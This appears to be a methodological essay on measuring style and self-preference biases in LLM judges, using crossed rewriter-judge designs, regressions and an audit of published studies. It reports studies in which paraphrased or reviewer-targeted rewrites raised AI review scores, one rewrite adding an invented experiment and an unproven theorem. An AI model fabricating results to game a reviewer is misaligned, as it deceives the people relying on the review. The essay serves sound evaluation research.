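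The neutral instruction is hard to follow. If the rewriter changes only three words, the result is nearly a copy of the original and controls for very little. If the rewriter's usual prose is confident, it may delete a few hedges. The neutral version would then contain part of the style effect, and comparing it with the confident version would underestimate that effect. It is worth counting the hedges and boosters in the neutral versions and checking that the rewriter changed about as many sentences in them as in the confident ones.

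Rewording alone can raise a score by as much as a change of style. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) collected papers that five AI conferences had not accepted and had models paraphrase only the abstracts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then reviewed each paper with its new abstract. Plain paraphrasing raised the average score from 4.2 to 4.6 on ICLR's 0–10 scale, from 3.0 to 3.5 on AAAI's 1–8 scale, and from 1.9 to 2.3 on ICML's 1–5 scale. The judges in the peer-review study scored the confident and tentative versions of a paper 0.14 to 0.78 points apart. The two studies used different judges, but an experiment that compared confident rewrites with originals could find a gain of this size even if confidence had no effect.

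These figures probably overstate the effect of a single neutral rewrite. Kaneko kept only papers that the reviewing models had scored below half of the maximum. If the gain was measured from those same scores, some of it is regression to the mean. The paraphrasing baseline also generated many paraphrases of each abstract, so if the reported score belongs to the best of them, some of the gain is luck. Three annotators rated how well a sample of the paraphrases kept the meaning, and their averages were between 1.5 and 1.8 out of 2, so the content may have changed slightly.

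Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar gain of 0.45 points out of ten across 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite this study alongside Kaneko's as evidence that paraphrasing and style affect review scores. But its rewrites were not neutral, because the rewriter was given the AI reviewer's score and criticisms and told to answer every criticism and aim for a perfect score.

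Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to style, partly because the rewrites contained more hedging and emphatic words. They read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that most changes were stylistic. But the rewrites had also added an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures to one paper and a new theorem without a proof to another. They rightly say that such additions don't improve the science, but a reviewer that takes a made-up experiment as real is still responding to content. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers are easy to game, but it doesn't show how much they reward rewording.

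### Crossing rewriters with judges

When a study uses only one rewriter, an apparent preference for confidence may be a preference for that model's version of confidence. Using several rewriters shows whether the effect holds more generally. In a crossed design, the same models also act as judges and every judge sees every rewriter's texts, so the researcher can measure how much judges favor their own rewrites.

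Suppose people wrote the base texts, and models A, B and C each rewrote all of them to sound confident. Each model then compared every rewrite with its original. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of comparisons that the rewrite won.

| Judge | Rewriter A | Rewriter B | Rewriter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 61 | 59 |
| B | 62 | 69 | 58 |
| C | 61 | 59 | 66 |

The diagonal cells, where each model judges its own rewrites, average 69 per cent and the other six average 60, so same-model preference adds 9 points.

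A judge that is generous to all rewrites can't produce this difference, and neither can a rewriter that is better than the others. Either would raise the diagonal and off-diagonal averages by the same amount, because each judge and each rewriter accounts for a third of the cells in both.

A smaller experiment would measure self-preference less accurately. If A were the only rewriter, we would compare judge A's 72 per cent with the other judges' 62 and 61, and the difference of 10.5 points from their average would include judge A's tendency to favour rewrites in general. If A were the only judge, we would compare the 72 per cent for its own rewrites with 61 and 59 for the other rewriters, and the difference of 12 points from their average would include rewriter A's skill.

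The table also lets us estimate each judge's bonus for its own texts separately. Judge C gives rewriter A's texts 61 per cent. On rewriter B's texts, judge A's figure is 2 points higher than judge C's (61 against 59), so we would expect judge A to give rewriter A's texts 63 per cent if another model had written them. It actually gives them 72 per cent, a bonus of 9 points. The same calculation gives 9 points for judges B and C, because these invented figures are unusually regular. With only two models, a researcher could calculate the average bonus but not how much of it came from each judge.

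Real judges differ much more. Yang and colleagues found that some models favour their own answers and others disfavour them, and even two versions of DeepSeek-V3 scored quite differently on their measure, with 0.226 for V3.2 and 0.024 for the earlier V3-0324. The average bonus could therefore be near zero even if one judge strongly favours its own answers and another strongly disfavours its own.

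In the story-ingredient test by Chae and colleagues, each of ten judges scored selections by each of ten authors. Before any adjustment for quality and severity, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points below the others', and Kimi K2.6 scored its own more than 0.90 points above the others'. After the adjustment, judges gave their own selections almost no bonus on average. Differences as large as those in the raw scores can evidently arise without any self-preference.

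### Subtracting the neutral rewrites

The 60 per cent win rate in the other six cells combines the effect of confidence with any effect of rewording itself. Suppose the three models also make neutral rewrites, and these win 56 per cent of comparisons with the originals when another model judges. The confident style then accounts for about 4 points, the difference between the two rates.

If each model had judged only its own confident rewrites, the win rate would have been 69 per cent, 19 points above an even chance. Of those 19 points, 9 come from same-model preference, 6 from rewording and 4 from confidence, but a researcher using that design might have attributed them all to confidence.

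Judges should also compare their own neutral rewrites with the originals. If the rewrites win 65 per cent of these comparisons, the same-model bonus is again 9 points and doesn't depend on the style. If they win only 60 per cent, the bonus is 4 points for neutral wording and 9 for confident wording. Rewriting both texts with one model would then fail to cancel the bonus, and a crossed design would reveal this.

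When models also write the base texts, each author has its own table like the one above. Three models in three roles make 27 combinations, and only six of them have a different model in each role. If the budget is tight, those six are the best ones for measuring the style effect. The three combinations in which one model fills every role are easy to misread, because the judge favors both the original and the rewrite. The two biases may cancel, making a strongly biased judge look impartial.

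### The matching regression

A regression estimates all these effects together, and it can cope with missing cells and unequal numbers of texts. For a judge that compares a rewrite with its original, a suitable model is:

log-odds(rewrite wins) = α + σ·styled + a(author) + r(rewriter) + j(judge) + m·[judge = rewriter] − n·[judge = author]

"Styled" is 1 for a confident rewrite and 0 for a neutral one, so α is the baseline advantage of being reworded and σ is the effect of the confident style. The author, rewriter and judge terms account for how hard the originals are to beat, how good the rewriter is, and how often the judge picks rewrites in general. Each square bracket equals 1 when the same model fills both roles and 0 otherwise. The bonus *n* has a minus sign because it favors the original.

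The researcher can add a similar term for models of the same family, let *m* vary from judge to judge, or let it differ between styled and neutral rewrites. A term for pairs in which a model rewrites its own text also makes sense, since such a rewrite may change the text less.

The log-odds of a win are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. They suit this model better than percentages because percentages stop at 100. If confident rewrites won 95 per cent of the time with other judges, adding a 9-point bonus for the judge's own rewrites would give an impossible 104. The log-odds for 60 and 69 per cent are 0.41 and 0.80, so the bonus in the invented table is about 0.40. Adding 0.40 to the log-odds for 95 per cent gives about 97 per cent. Log-odds also fit the Bradley–Terry model that Chen, Wang and colleagues use, in which the log-odds of a win are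 the difference in quality plus the judge's bias.

The authors in the invented experiment are people, so the author terms drop out. The estimates are about 0.24 for rewording, 0.16 for confidence and 0.40 for same-model preference. They sum to 0.80, which converts back to the 69 per cent on the diagonal.

The confident version's win rate depends on how we count ties. In the peer-review study, GPT-5.5 gave the confident version the higher score for 20 per cent of papers and the tentative version for 8 per cent, and tied on the other 72 per cent. The confident version wins 71 per cent of the time if we drop the ties, and 56 per cent if we count each tie as half a win. An ordered version of the regression, which treats "worse", "equal" and "better" as three steps, avoids this choice.

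The verdicts are also not independent, because each text appears in many cells and one odd text can affect every one of those cells. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole texts rather than single verdicts.

### A regression for scores

For judges that give scores, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, worked out a regression that separates self-preference from quality:

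judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ·[own answer] + λ·[same family] + η

Here δ is the judge's general leniency and β is how closely its scores follow those of human raters. γ is the bonus it gives its own answers, λ is the bonus it gives answers by other models in its family, and η allows for differences between qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If human raters score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one it didn't.

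Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers by nine models from 2023 and 2024, with three trained human raters per answer and the same nine models as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but the models' average scores were so close that a bonus of 0.02 could change their ranking. The main results held when the researchers replaced the linear statistical model with an ordered one, and when they replaced the human raters with models from other families.

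The regression assumes that human raters and judges have the same preferences on things like style, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge rates confident prose higher than people do, and also writes confidently, the regression counts its preference for confidence as self-preference. Style rewrites can separate the two by providing confident and neutral text from every model.

Errors in the human scores can also inflate the bonus. If the raters miss part of what makes a judge's own answers better, γ may include that part. The raters all gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, but a measure of agreement that corrects for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Such measures tend to be low when nearly all the scores are high, so it is hard to tell how reliable the scores are.

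Newer studies use other judges as controls. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. This removes preferences that models share but people don't, and the remaining bias was positive for most pairs. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, compares each of its three judges with the other two on the same response. Only the Google judge clearly favoured models by its own maker, and having a judge score its exact model changed the three-judge average by only about 0.01. Because only one of the three judges showed a clear bias, the same-model term should be allowed to vary by judge.

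### Edits by people or by rules

All the designs so far use models to rewrite the texts, so a habit that all models share could still look like a style effect. As a check, human editors could write confident and neutral versions of 50 of the texts, and the judges would compare these in the same way as the models' rewrites. If confidence adds 4 points in the models' rewrites and about the same in the human ones, the shared habits of models are not the cause. Human editors have habits too, though, and the researcher would have to make sure that they didn't use a chatbot.

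Fixed rules, such as the word lists used for edits in the peer-review study, cost less than editors. Because such edits can be clumsy, they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

Rules can also replace the gold judgment. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used tasks in which a program can check whether an edit improves a draft. It compared how often the model that wrote the draft accepted verified improvements with how often a fresh model that hadn't seen the draft being written accepted them. It found no detectable difference across four model families. In a pilot, models had seemed harder on their own drafts, but this did not replicate. The result covers only instructions that a program can verify, which excludes most questions of style.

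### An audit of published designs

The table lists who filled each part in some of the studies in which models rewrote texts, and which relation between the models remained.

| Study | Base author | Rewriter | Judge | Remaining relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and Feng, word swap | The judge | Llama 3.3 70B | Three Llama models, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3 | Three judges share the rewriter's family |
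| Mahbub and Feng, paraphrase | The judge's competitor | The judge | The same five | The judge is the rewriter, and only one answer changes |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | The judge and its competitor | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama and Qwen models | None by family, with DeepSeek-V3 off the gold panel |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Researchers | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five others | One judge shares the rewriter's family |
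| Kaneko | Researchers | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, OLMo 3, Qwen 3 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Same model in 3 of 15 pairings |
| Baumann and colleagues | Researchers | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same model in 2 of 6 pairings, same family in 2 more |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, two other chatbots, four reward models | One judge fills all three parts |
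| Shin and Sala | Varies by dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | A panel that includes Llama 3.1 8B | One judge is the rewriter |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares two rewrites by Claude Opus 5, any bias from the relation between the models cancels out if both rewrites contain about the same amount of Opus's wording and that wording affects Sonnet's judgments equally in confident and tentative prose. The bias doesn't cancel out when Sonnet compares a rewrite with an original, because only the rewrite contains Opus's wording.

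The published averages show no sign of a family bonus, but they don't rule one out. The confident rewrites scored 0.10 points below the originals both with Sonnet and on average with the other five judges. For the tentative rewrites, the drop was 0.51 with Sonnet and 0.50 with the others. However, the other judges' score changes for the confident rewrites ranged from −0.55 to +0.12, so Sonnet could score rewritten papers lower in general, offsetting a bonus of a few tenths of a point for Opus's rewrites. Having GPT-5.5 rewrite even 100 of the papers would have made it possible to test this.

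Baumann and colleagues report that GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more after rewriting than the Claude reviewer's, and consider this consistent with self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may simply respond more to any rewrite. Only a Claude rewriter could have shown whether the pattern reverses. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each served as both rewriter and reviewer, so the design could show whether a model favours its own rewrites over those of a closely related model. That comparison would need to account for GPT-5.4 being the more effective rewriter with every reviewer.

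Kaneko's study comes closest to the full table of rewriters and judges, and two of its rewriters, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, come from different model families than any of the judges. Scores rose more when the rewriter and the judge were the same model, clearly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly for Gemini 2.5. However, this comparison uses paraphrases from the main experiment, where the rewriter was shown the scores of its earlier attempts and tried to raise them. A model may be better at working out how to raise scores from a copy of itself, which would produce the same pattern even if no model preferred its own wording. The plain paraphrases would give a cleaner test, but the paper reports only a single average for them at each conference.

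### What a crossed design can't separate

The calculation for same-model preference treats every pair of different models as unrelated. If judge B learned from text generated by model A, it may also favour A's rewrites, which is the preference leakage described earlier. Suppose this adds 4 points to judge B's figure for rewriter A in the invented table. The off-diagonal cells would then average 60.7 per cent instead of 60, and same-model preference would appear to be 8.3 points instead of 9. The estimated style effect would still be 4 points, because judge B would presumably favour A's neutral rewrites too, raising their average by the same 0.7 points.

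The problem is worse if all the judges were trained on one popular model's outputs, because they might all favour its rewrites. The regression would then attribute their shared preference to that rewriter's skill. Since training data is rarely public, the best precaution is to use rewriters from several developers and check whether the style effect is similar for each.

An outside rewriter adds its own stylistic habits to the text, even if no judge is related to it. After rewriting, the papers in Baumann and colleagues' study were 6.5 per cent more similar to one another by an embedding measure. Part of this may come from the shared instruction to please a reviewer, but some probably comes from the rewriters' habits. A neutral rewrite controls for those habits only if they are equally strong in the styled version. It can't control for a word like "certainly", which both expresses confidence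 and is typical of a particular model's prose.

The identity of the base author may also be uncertain. Some of the researchers who submitted the ICLR papers in the table probably used a chatbot to polish their prose. A detector classified 21 per cent of the reviews at the same conference as fully AI-generated. If Claude had already polished a paper, a Claude rewrite might add little of Claude's style, and a Claude judge's self-preference would then favour the rewrite less.

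Cost is a fairly small obstacle. With 200 questions and three models in each role, there are 600 base texts. Each rewriter makes a confident and a neutral version of every text, which gives 3,600 rewrites. Each judge then compares every rewrite with its original in both orders, which gives 21,600 verdicts. A design with one author, one outside rewriter and the same three judges needs 400 rewrites and 2,400 verdicts.

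Assigning each base text at random to one of the three rewriters cuts the full design to 1,200 rewrites and 7,200 verdicts. All the judges still read the same rewrites, so differences between the texts largely cancel out of the estimate of same-model preference. For long documents, Baumann and colleagues paid about $0.25 to rewrite a paper. At that price, having three rewriters each produce confident and neutral versions of 504 papers would cost about $760, excluding the reviews.

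Smaller effects take more texts to detect, whatever the design. If each cell of the invented table came from 200 texts and all the verdicts were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5 points for the same-model bonus of 9, and about 4 points for the style effect of 4. A researcher could conclude that judges favour their own rewrites, but not that they favour confident writing. Halving the margins would take four times as many texts.

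### What a paper should report

Few studies can afford every control, but a paper can let readers see which ones it used and what they leave open. It should report:

- the exact version of every model that wrote, rewrote, judged or checked a text, and any family, parent model or training data that these models are known to share
- whether the judge saw a label or an earlier message that revealed who wrote a text
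- the instruction for each rewrite, the share of sentences that it altered, and the number of style markers before and after
- the results for neutral rewrites, separately for judges' own rewrites and other models' rewrites
- the results for every combination of author, rewriter and judge, since an average over judges can hide one that favours itself
- the share of ties, how the analysis counted them, and margins of error that treat each text as one unit
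- the number of rewrites that failed the content check, and the style effect with and without them.

The paper should also disclose any relation that the design leaves in place and state which way it could bias the result. For the peer-review study, this means disclosing that Claude Opus 5 wrote every rewrite and is related to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any family bonus would make Sonnet rate the rewrites too high relative to the originals, but it would affect the comparison between confident and tentative versions only if the bonus differed between them, and the paper should state this too.
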